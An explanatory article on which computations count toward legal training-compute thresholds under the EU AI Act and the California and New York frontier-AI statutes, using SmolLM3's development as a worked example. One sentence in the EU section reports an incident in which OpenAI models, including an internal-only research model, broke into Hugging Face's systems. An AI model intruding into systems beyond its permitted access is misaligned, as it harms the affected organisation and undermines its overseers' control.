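# Do experiments, aborted runs and ablations count toward an AI model's legal training compute?

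## What is computed besides the final training run?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The European Union and several US states use it to identify models that need closer oversight, and they place extra legal duties on the developer once a model passes a fixed threshold. Applying these rules requires deciding which operations to count, because only part of the computing happens in the run that produces the model people eventually use. The developer also trains small trial versions, compares settings, generates data and deletes much of it, and sometimes abandons a run and starts again.

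### Counting operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure (the architecture). During training, the computer feeds the model text cut into short pieces called tokens and measures how badly the model predicts each next token. This error is the loss. The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each adjustment is a parameter update, and a large run makes millions of them.

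The unit for this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A FLOP count is a quantity, but people easily confuse it with FLOP per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference in *Training Compute Thresholds* with a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second.

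For most language models one can estimate the total without watching any chips. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each weight, the backward pass, takes about four more. That gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) includes this formula in its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (from here on, the Guidelines). Take SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens:

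6 × (3 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P is the number of active parameters.

The Guidelines also allow a count based on hardware use, calculated as number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The Commission gives the example of a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

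Neither method determines which runs to count. Chip hours accumulate for everything run on the cluster, including crashed jobs, and the token count D depends on which tokens the person doing the calculation includes.

### Why laws use compute

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, as consolidated in July 2026). Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

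California's threshold is 10^26 operations. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If its annual revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York adopted the same threshold and very similar duties in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), effective January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted a law with the same threshold and starting date as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

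SmolLM3's training compute is one-fiftieth of the EU threshold and one five-hundredth of the American ones. But it exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the lower mark above which the European Commission treats a model that can generate language as "general-purpose".

Legislators had two main reasons for choosing compute. The first is that it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the loss a model reaches, and a lower loss tends to come with greater capability. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the 10^25 threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models. The second reason is that developers can calculate compute before training begins, once they have chosen P and D, whereas they can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. California wrote this preference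 into its statute, which requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, how far developers can tell before training whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the amount a given capability requires, and they recommend it only as an initial filter. The scaling laws relate a model's loss to the compute used to train that model, and don't include the compute its developers used to work out how to train it.

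### One model from first idea to release

Developers seldom publish much about their failed and preliminary runs, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open models, did so for SmolLM3. Its *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the false starts as well as the successes.

The team wanted a model that would fit on a phone and handle several languages, mathematics, code and long documents. Because of the phone requirement, the team chose a size of 3 billion parameters without running any experiments. It also chose a dense architecture for the same reason, since a mixture of experts has to keep all its parameters in memory. The team then took an existing design as its baseline and made it a rule to test every change before adopting it.

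Most of the tests were ablations, runs in which developers change or remove one design choice to see what difference it makes. The team's standard set-up in the guide is a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on eight H100 chips. By the formula, that is around 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of the final run. To test SmolLM3's own design, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, a little under 1% of the number used in the final run. When a change passed, it became part of the baseline for the next test. The team first tested "tied embeddings", in which the model's input and output share one table of token representations, and then changes to the attention mechanism. It ran more than a hundred ablations over the whole project.

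If the planned model is too big for ablations, developers train a proxy model, a smaller one used to predict how a choice will work in the large one. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Its developers ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters, half a billion of them active. In Hugging Face's experience, developers can confidently drop a change that does harm at small scale, but they need to test a helpful one for longer before they rely on it.

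Other runs form a hyperparameter sweep, which varies a setting such as the learning rate and keeps the rest fixed. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Hugging Face trained its 1-billion-parameter model at four learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.05. At the highest rate, the loss rose sharply almost immediately and never recovered, and at the lowest, the model learned too slowly. The team also compared rates at SmolLM3's full size, on 100 billion tokens, and chose 0.0002. A rate of 0.0003 did slightly better, but the team judged it more likely to become unstable over a long run.

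The best setting shifts as models and datasets grow, so some developers run a scaling-law series. Hugging Face describes how the developers of DeepSeek LLM, another Chinese model, went about it:

1. They trained small models at a ladder of compute budgets, from about 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP, trying many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed before each update).
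2. At each budget they kept the combinations whose loss came close to the best, typically within a margin such as 0.25%.
3. They fitted a curve through these points and read off the settings for a far larger run.

Developers run experiments to select training data, in which they keep the architecture fixed and vary the mixture of sources. Intuition is a poor guide to which sources will help. For example, a large collection of scientific papers can make a small model worse, perhaps because the papers are so specialised and narrow in style. Many developers also have an existing model write synthetic data. They might generate a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the ten best. Generating text requires only forward passes, but the rejected solutions take as much compute per token as the ones they keep.

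The team then began the main run on 384 chips. After a trillion tokens, an unexpected problem forced them to begin again from the first step. This is called a restart, and the abandoned first attempt is an aborted run, which is a run that stops before its planned end and is never resumed. A rollback loses less work. Developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. If the loss suddenly jumps, they can return to the last good checkpoint and continue from there, perhaps skipping the text that seems to have caused the trouble. If the checkpoint dates from step 100,000 and the jump comes at step 104,000, the team loses only 4,000 steps of work.

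Developers can also train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint. In one test that Hugging Face describes, researchers check whether a run could use larger batches by continuing one copy with the old batch size and another with the larger one. They adopt the larger size only if the two loss curves match. The copy they drop is a discarded branch, which was trained from the real model's checkpoint but whose weights are not in the released model.

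Alongside all this, Hugging Face ran evaluations, which score a model's answers to questions without updating its weights. It needed so many that it cut most of its benchmarks to 1,000 questions each to save time. After pre-training, the long first phase on trillions of tokens, Hugging Face post-trained SmolLM3 to answer with or without a written-out chain of reasoning. Post-training changes the released weights, so it counts here as part of the final training run.

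Larger companies do the same kinds of work, and some also train whole models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined.

### Four routes into the released model

These activities have little in common as engineering. To decide which of them count, it helps to ask what remains of each in the released model.

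Some compute contributes to the released model **through the weights**, by performing the updates that led from the beginning of the run to the final parameter values. Compute can also contribute **through the data**, by producing material that the model then trains on.

A sweep affects the final model only **through a choice**, made either by a researcher or by a program that picks the best score. Hugging Face could delete every model from its learning-rate tests and SmolLM3 would be identical, as long as the chosen rate of 0.0002 was kept. Some compute has **no effect on the final model**, such as a safety test of the finished model that leads to no change, or a job that crashes because a chip failed and yields no useful information.

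| Work | What it leaves behind | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training and post-training | The released weights | Weights |
| Synthetic data the model trains on | Training text | Data |
| Synthetic data rejected during selection | A better selection of training text | Data |
| Hyperparameter sweep | A setting | Choice |
| Scaling-law series | A rule for choosing settings | Choice |
| Ablation, on a proxy model or at full size | A design decision | Choice |
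| Data-selection experiment | Proportions for the data mixture | Choice |
| Discarded branch | The result of a comparison | Choice |
| Aborted run, or steps undone by a rollback | At most, knowledge of what went wrong | Choice or none |
| Evaluation during development | A score that decides between options | Choice |
| Evaluation of the finished model | Nothing, if no change follows | None |

Rejected synthetic data is the least obvious entry. If a developer generates a hundred solutions and keeps the best ten, no model trains on the other ninety. But the ten could be chosen as the best of a hundred only because the other ninety were generated, so the compute used to generate the ninety belongs with the data that was kept. If the developer discards the whole batch, nothing reaches the training set, and the developer learns at most how not to generate data. The Commission's Guidelines similarly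 set apart compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans".

The table gives only the usual routes because later events can change them. A branch that developers planned to discard enters through the weights if they later average it into the final model. So does an aborted run if they resume training from its last checkpoint. If they use the aborted run's half-trained model to generate training text, its compute enters through the data. A developer who keeps a running count may therefore have to reclassify a run months after it ends.

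## What does EU law tell developers to count?

Article 51(2) of the AI Act bases the 10^25 FLOP presumption on "the cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The Act doesn't define "cumulative" or list the runs that make up a model's training.

Under recital 111, total training compute includes the computation for any work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties of their own.

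This wording supports two opposite answers for experiments. A developer who trains fifty small models to find a good learning rate intends to make the final model more capable, so the whole sweep could count. The activities the recital lists are only examples, so they don't rule this out, and one of them (generating data) doesn't update the model's weights. On the other hand, the recital explains an article about the computation used for a model's own training, and a sweep trains other models. Pre-training, fine-tuning and data generation also all contribute either weights or text to the released model.

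The official interpretation is in Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

### What Annex A.1 includes and leaves out

The annex begins by defining "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or when a provider is checking whether its model belongs in that class, it means the cumulative amount. A provider therefore uses the narrower count for the 10^23 mark and the broader one for the 10^25 threshold.

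The difference between the narrow and broad counts can decide how a model is classified. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private training text and 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model on it. The narrow count is 9 × 10^22, just under the lower mark, because generating text updates no weights. If the developer uses a hundred times as much compute for each step, the broad count applies. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, although training alone took 9 × 10^24.

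The Commission declined to write a complete list for the broad count, because training methods are too varied and change too quickly. Its general rule is that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This differs subtly from recital 111, which covers activities meant to improve the model, whether or not they succeed. A run that crashes and teaches nobody anything would therefore fit the recital but not the Commission's rule.

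Three kinds of compute count by name:

- **Parameter updates.** Any compute that directly contributes to them counts, in pre-training or later.
- **Private synthetic data.** If the public can't access the data, the provider counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it rejected.
- **Combined weights.** If the provider merges or averages several sets of weights, or starts training from existing ones, it counts the compute that trained them.

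The annex then gives six examples of compute that providers "need not" include. They reach the released model by quite different routes:

| Compute a provider may leave out | Route into the released model |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Data |
| Purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming | None, or a choice |
| Work that helps only through lessons learnt by humans | Choice |
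| Training the parent model used in distillation | Data |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Data, in the form of scores |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Weights, but as repeated work |

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, parent model. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning so that training can favour the better ones. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, which are needed again for the backward pass. Developers who are short of memory delete them and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them adds another forward pass, which raises the work from about six operations per parameter and token to eight without improving the model.

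No single principle explains the list. Leaving out diagnostic work follows from the general rule, since a test that doesn't improve a model adds nothing to its capabilities. The rule doesn't explain leaving out a parent model's training, which contributes a great deal to the student. If a developer trained a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distilled it into a student with 2 × 10^24, the student's total would include its own training and the compute used to generate any private text the parent produced for it, but none of the 5 × 10^25. The Commission leaves out the compute behind public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

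### The "lessons learnt by humans" test

The most important exclusion for experiments covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's two examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques and a failed experiment in generating synthetic data whose results the developer throws away.

This exclusion makes a real difference to the total. A successful ablation does contribute to the capabilities of the final model, which is why developers run it, so under the general rule alone it would count. The Commission takes it out again because of the way the benefit reaches the model. The wording implies a test in three steps:

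1. Did the computation improve the model's capabilities at all? If it didn't, the general rule doesn't cover it.
2. Did any of its output go into the released model or its training, as weights, text or scores? If so, it counts, unless another exclusion applies.
3. If only knowledge was carried over, did people do the learning? If so, the provider may leave the compute out.

A quick check is whether the staff could still train the same model from their notes if every file from the experiment were deleted. For Hugging Face's learning-rate tests, they could. If they would need a checkpoint or dataset from the experiment, it contributed more than knowledge.

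Under this wording, a run's size and timing don't determine whether it is excluded. A full-scale run of 10^24 FLOP can qualify for the exclusion. If a run's weights become the starting point for the final model, it doesn't qualify, however small it was. Because of the word "only", an experiment can also lose its exclusion later if someone reuses one of its outputs.

Many ablations serve a particular model that the developer has already decided to build. A reading that includes these ablations fits the Commission's text better than one limited to "exploratory" research, though the Commission hasn't confirmed it. The word "exploratory" comes from the Commission's first example, which follows "such as", and the condition itself concerns how the benefit reaches the model.

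The words "by humans" are harder to interpret. A program can run a sweep, pick the best setting and start the main run without anyone looking at the results. No human has learnt a lesson, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't apply and the sweep counts. But the model would be identical if an engineer had read the same setting off a chart and typed it in.

This problem grows as developers automate more of their research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that AI companies have described their systems as heavily involved in AI research and development. If an AI agent designs the ablations and acts on the results, the agent learns the lessons. The Guidelines don't settle whether the Commission would read "humans" literally, in which case automating research would raise a model's count, or as shorthand for whoever runs the project.

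They also don't explain why they draw the line at lessons learned by people. A likely reason is that lessons are harder than weights or datasets to trace to the models that use them. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^23 FLOP to learn that a new attention mechanism works, and then uses it in five models. It isn't obvious whether to count the full amount toward each model, a fifth toward each, or all of it toward the first.

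### When a model begins

Another passage of the Guidelines seems to exclude early experiments from the count. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run". A footnote describes this as the foundational run on a large amount of data, which may follow "smaller experimental training runs". On this view, those experiments take place before the model exists. Everything the provider does to the model after the large run starts, even after release, belongs to the same lifecycle.

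Some compute used before the large run counts. Developers often generate synthetic data before pre-training, and Annex A.1 includes the compute used to generate it if the data is private. The annex also includes the compute used to train any older weights from which the run starts. The lifecycle rule, by contrast, determines when duties such as risk assessment begin, and it prevents each new version from becoming a separate model with its own paperwork. The rule lends support to leaving out early experiments, but the provider still needs to apply the test in the annex.

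The Guidelines may cover more of a model's lifecycle than Recital 111, which concerns enhancements "prior to deployment". The Commission expects a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's lifecycle. Under this approach, a provider that releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it with another 3 × 10^24 would cross the threshold after release.

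The Act also has an exclusion for research, but it doesn't address whether the compute spent on a proxy model counts towards a different model that the developer later sells. Article 3(63), read with Recital 97, leaves models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" out of the definition of a general-purpose model until they are placed on the market, meaning first supplied for use in the EU. A proxy model normally fits that description, so its developer doesn't have to prepare documentation for it.

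The exclusion may not apply even if a model stays inside the company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines, placing on the market can include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. She starts from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

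### How the wording changed

The first draft of the guidelines was clearer about experiments. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published it in April 2025 as *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft counted only work done as part of training or "directly feeding into" it. It expressly excluded activities before the large pre-training run, such as research and development, prototyping and testing, "smaller test runs, and hyperparameter tuning".

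The Commission removed that sentence from the final version in July and replaced the time-based boundary with one based on how compute contributes to the model. The old boundary was simple to apply, but it fitted synthetic data badly because the draft counted data generation, much of which happens before pre-training. It also did not expressly exclude experiments during or after the main run, such as trials of post-training methods. The human-lessons test applies to experiments at any stage.

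The change removed the explicit mention of hyperparameter tuning, so a provider who wants to leave it out of the count now has to argue that it falls within a more abstract formula. The Commission probably meant the new formula to cover the old examples, because it kept the draft's description of the large run as something that may follow smaller experimental ones. The deletion could also mean, though this is less likely, that the Commission wanted some of this work to count.

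The Commission also had outside advice from a pool of 15 experts, which its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran between September 2024 and June 2025. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) wrote the resulting study on compute, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, which carries a notice that it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

The authors call their approach "inclusionary by-default", but its starting point is narrower than the Commission's. They presume that compute counts if it directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model. For unclear cases they propose two questions:

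- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs specific to that model, which depend on the model's current state?

Compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. The paper's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11. The search updated no weights, but the paper counts it because its results depended on what the network had learnt by then and would have been much less useful for training another network. A rule that counted only weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

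For experiments, the answer to both questions is no. Erben and colleagues discuss them as discarded branches, a term they use broadly for runs that test ideas or check how a design scales. They accept that such runs use significant compute, but see them as "contributing to the general advancement of the field" rather than to one model. They compare the insights from these runs to those a developer takes from earlier research, and recommend counting only the final training run.

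That comparison works for Hugging Face, which published its experiments for others to use. It is less convincing for a company that keeps its results secret, since they help the company rather than the field. A learning rate tuned for one model at one size also contributes little beyond that model. The Commission reached a similar result without relying on this argument, and its test does not depend on whether anyone outside the company benefits.

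On several other points the Commission went its own way:

| Question | April 2025 draft | Erben and colleagues | Final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments before pre-training | Out, by name | Out | Out if they help only through human lessons |
| Discarded branches | Not named | Out | Not named; the general rule and exclusions apply |
| Synthetic data | In, with estimates allowed | Out if reusable for other models | In, unless publicly accessible |
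| Training auxiliary models | Not named | Usually out, but in if the models train each other | Out |
| Joining several models in a mixture of experts | Add them all | Count only the largest | Add them all |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the result by under 5% | Techniques totalling under 20% need no detailed tracking | 30% error margin |

The sharpest disagreement is over synthetic data. The experts wanted to exclude the compute used to generate any data that a developer could reuse for other models, much as nobody counts the effort of writing human text. They pointed out that auditors would struggle to identify which model had generated a dataset. They also didn't want developers who make their own data to be treated differently from those who buy it. But they acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation by name. The Commission followed the recital and exempted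 only public data.

The two approaches can also differ tenfold when developers join models together. The experts give the example of a mixture-of-experts model built from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. They would count 10^25 FLOP, the amount for the largest component, while the Commission's rule on combined weights gives 10^26. The experts admitted that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they saw no evidence that this was likely to become common.

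### How exact the count must be

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers have to make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If they expect to exceed the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how they calculated it.

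A 30% margin makes a large difference near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A provider that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. To be sure that its true total is under the threshold, the provider would need an estimate no higher than about 7.7 × 10^24. An estimate between that and 10^25 doesn't automatically free the provider from notifying, because the duty can arise as soon as the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold.

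It is less clear whether a provider may use the margin to leave something out. If private synthetic data made up 15% of the true total, an estimate that ignored it would still be within the margin. But the Commission says it allows the margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, and that reason doesn't justify omitting an amount the provider knows. Providers also have to document their assumptions, so a deliberate omission should be visible in the documentation. The 20% rule in the experts' study, by contrast, expressly allowed providers to leave small techniques out of detailed tracking.

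The choice of estimation method alone can push the error past the allowed margin. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on hardware use and the other on parameters and tokens, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. At that ratio, a provider that reports the lower figure when the higher one is correct is off by 40% of the reported amount, which exceeds the margin. The error in the opposite case is 29%, just inside the margin. The experts therefore wanted providers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, which would be about 18% away from either in the average case. The Commission instead lets providers choose one method.

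### How firm the guidance is

The Guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one. A court could include experiments by putting more weight on the word "intended" in recital 111, or exclude them by stressing that Article 51 refers to the model's own training. Until a court rules, the Commission's interpretation matters in practice because the Commission will base its enforcement on it. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

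The European Commission says the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, and it can amend or withdraw its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as a whole. In May 2026, the Commission's publication page for the Guidelines still offered only the July 2025 text.

The AI Act sets the threshold, but the Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. EU legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026, and the Council gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The consolidated text from July still contains the 10^25 presumption.

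Official answers to common questions have added little on experiments. The European Commission's FAQ on the Guidelines restates the threshold and stresses that each case needs its own assessment, but doesn't mention experiments or failed runs. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has since published another set of answers, which covers how compute thresholds relate to systemic risk, and that supervision has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. A provider unsure whether to count an automated sweep can ask in those discussions, but other developers may never learn the answer.

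## What do the California and New York statutes count?

American developers have much less text to work with than European ones. California and New York each define the count in two short paragraphs, and the wording is almost identical in both states. Neither statute mentions most of the activities that make counting difficult.

### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if it "was trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

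Under the next paragraph, that quantity "shall include computing for the original training run". It also includes computing for later changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", which can be "any subsequent fine-tuning", reinforcement learning or another material modification.

The Legislature didn't specify whether experiments, ablations, failed runs, synthetic data or evaluations count. It also gave no method of estimation and no margin of error comparable to the Commission's 30%. The definition is wider than the EU's in one respect, because it counts operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower its total by training in a whole-number format.

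Post-training clearly counts. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model. Published summaries do little to clarify whether anything outside this sequence counts. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) repeats the statutory list, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shortens it to the original run and "subsequent modifications".

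### Two readings of the same words

On a narrow reading, experiments stay out of the count. The argument goes like this:

1. The threshold applies to the compute that one particular model "was trained using".
2. The Legislature tied training to weights, defining a model weight as a parameter "that is adjusted through training".
3. An experiment adjusts the weights of a different model, such as a proxy model or a branch that the developer later deletes.
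4. The items on the statutory list all belong to one line of weights. There is an original training run, in the singular, followed by changes to the model it produced.
5. The compute used in an experiment therefore counts toward the experimental model, and not toward the released one.

The choice of verb also favours this reading. The Legislature used "trained" for the compute count, although its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and "development" would cover experiments.

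The broad reading rests on different premises:

1. "Shall include" sets a minimum. The Legislature didn't write that the quantity "consists of" the listed items.
2. California courts usually treat a list introduced by "includes" as a set of examples.
3. Developers run experiments in order to train the final model well. In ordinary speech, they trained it "using" that compute, much as builders put up a house using scaffolding that they later take away.
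4. The Legislature directed that the Act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and one of its stated aims is to track the frontier of AI research.
5. A court may therefore add experiments to the list.

The text best supports the broad reading for post-training, where the argument doesn't depend on reading the statute's list as open. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its base model in fifty different ways and releases one version. Each trial is literally "subsequent fine-tuning" that the developer applied to a preceding foundation model, and the statute covers "any" such fine-tuning. A defender of the narrow reading would answer that the other forty-nine trials produced forty-nine other models, each with its own total. That answer depends on the first paragraph of the definition, which limits the count to what a single model was trained using.

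### How courts read "include"

California's usual rule supports the broad reading. Kennard (2002), in *Flanagan v. Flanagan*, wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court that "includes" is "ordinarily a term of enlargement rather than limitation". The case was about secretly recorded telephone calls, and the statute said that a "confidential communication" includes certain conversations. The California Attorney General took the same approach to a law that repays district attorneys' expenses, "including expenses incurred in a sister state", under which the law could also cover the cost of hiring a lawyer in Canada.

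A developer could reply that the Legislature knew how to mark a list as open. SB 53 says that a public computing cluster "shall include, but not be limited to" several elements, while the compute clause omits "but not be limited to". This reply isn't strong, because under the *Flanagan* rule "includes" normally leaves a list open on its own, and drafters often vary such phrases within a long bill.

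The more important question is what a court may add to an open list. In a 1982 discrimination case, the California Supreme Court considered whether high blood pressure could be a "physical handicap". The court declined to limit the term to the listed impairments because the legislature had defined it with "includes" rather than "means". But it still expected officials and judges to look for handicaps that were physical.

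SB 53 defines what a frontier model "means" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, and uses "include" only in explaining that quantity. Any computing a court adds to the count must still have been used to train the model. The open list can cover computing the Legislature didn't name, such as the training of two sets of weights that the developer later merges, but it doesn't make the training of a separate proxy model count as training of the released one.

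The California Supreme Court's *The People v. John R. Arias*, decided in 2008, shows how firmly courts may hold to such limits. Police had found drugs behind a clip-in panel under a car's steering column, and prosecutors charged the driver with possessing a "false compartment". The statute gave three examples after the words "including, but not limited to", one of which was original factory equipment that someone had modified. The driver hadn't modified the panel. The court held that the space behind it wasn't a false compartment, for two reasons that also apply to SB 53:

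- **Every word should have some effect.** If unmodified equipment counted too, the word "modified" would have no purpose. Likewise, if every training run counted, the legislature would have had no reason to specify the "original" one.
- **Additions should resemble the examples.** The court restricted general terms to things similar to those listed. The items in SB 53 resemble each other in that each helps to form the weights of the model under assessment.

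The court also doubted that the legislature would have left such a far-reaching case off its list of examples if it had wanted to cover it. The same doubt applies to experiments. Final runs took a minority of R&D compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, so counting everything else could more than double some totals.

*Arias* was a criminal case, and courts read criminal statutes more strictly. SB 53 carries civil penalties and must be read liberally. But its purposes support both counting experiments and excluding them, because the Legislature also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A count that included experiments could bring a company that tries many ideas on modest models under the statute.

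The singular word "run" doesn't support the narrow reading, because under the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 16* (1937) the singular includes the plural, and the compute definition is part of that code. New York has the same rule in the New York State Senate's *Number, singular and plural* (2014). A developer that trains a model in several consecutive runs therefore can't count only the first. The word "original" supports the narrow reading better, because it contrasts with "subsequent" and so most naturally refers to the training from which the later modifications start.

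On balance, the narrow reading is stronger for experiments that train separate models. It is less certain for discarded fine-tuning trials because the phrase "any subsequent fine-tuning" could cover them, although the first paragraph of the definition probably excludes them too.

New York courts begin with a less definite rule about "including". Desmond (1945) wrote in *Red Hook Cold Storage Co. v. Department of Labor* that the word has "several shades of meaning depending on the context". State labour law defined a factory as a place of manufacturing, "including" operations such as bottling and canning. Two cold-storage companies sorted apples by machine and argued that they didn't operate factories. The court ruled against them, with two dissents, because the legislature wanted to protect workers from machinery and such a list didn't exclude "others of the same kind".

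A New York court could read a law about catastrophic risk just as protectively. But the apple sorters faced much the same danger as cannery workers. An ablation uses the same chips and arithmetic as a final run, but the small model it produces is not as dangerous as the final model. Anyone arguing for the broad reading in New York would have to show that the knowledge from the ablation makes the released model more dangerous, and that the legislature meant to count compute for that reason.

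### Runs that begin but never finish

SB 53's definition of "frontier developer" also depends on compute. It covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on that model to meet the threshold.

A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a run if it plans to use more than 10^26 operations. Shortly before the bill passed, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or plans to train" such a model. The enacted text is narrower because it excludes a company that plans a run but hasn't initiated any training.

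Read literally, the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" conflict. A frontier model is one that "was trained" past the threshold, so a model still in its first week of training isn't one yet, and its developer hasn't initiated the training of one. The words "initiated" and "intends" in the definition of a frontier developer would then have no effect. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the planned model as a frontier model when deciding who is a frontier developer.

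A company's status becomes uncertain if it abandons the run below the threshold. It initiated the training, but it never used the remaining compute and no longer "intends to use" it. The present tense of "intends" suggests that the company loses the status when it drops the plan. Until then, employees who assess safety risks have whistleblower protection, and the largest companies must already have their safety framework in place. The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report if it never releases the model.

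None of this adds the abandoned run's operations to the next model's total. The wording on intended compute helps decide whom the law covers and when, and the definition measures each model's compute separately. If anything, the wording on intended compute supports the narrow reading, since it refers to computing power used "to train the frontier model".

It also limits how far the law reaches down the supply chain. Suppose a small company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The fine-tuned version is probably a frontier model, because the original run counts. But the small company isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't use that much compute itself.

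### The cost tests that both states dropped

Earlier bills in both states counted the cost of computing as well as the number of operations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the same threshold of 10^26 operations but covered a model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have been covered in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

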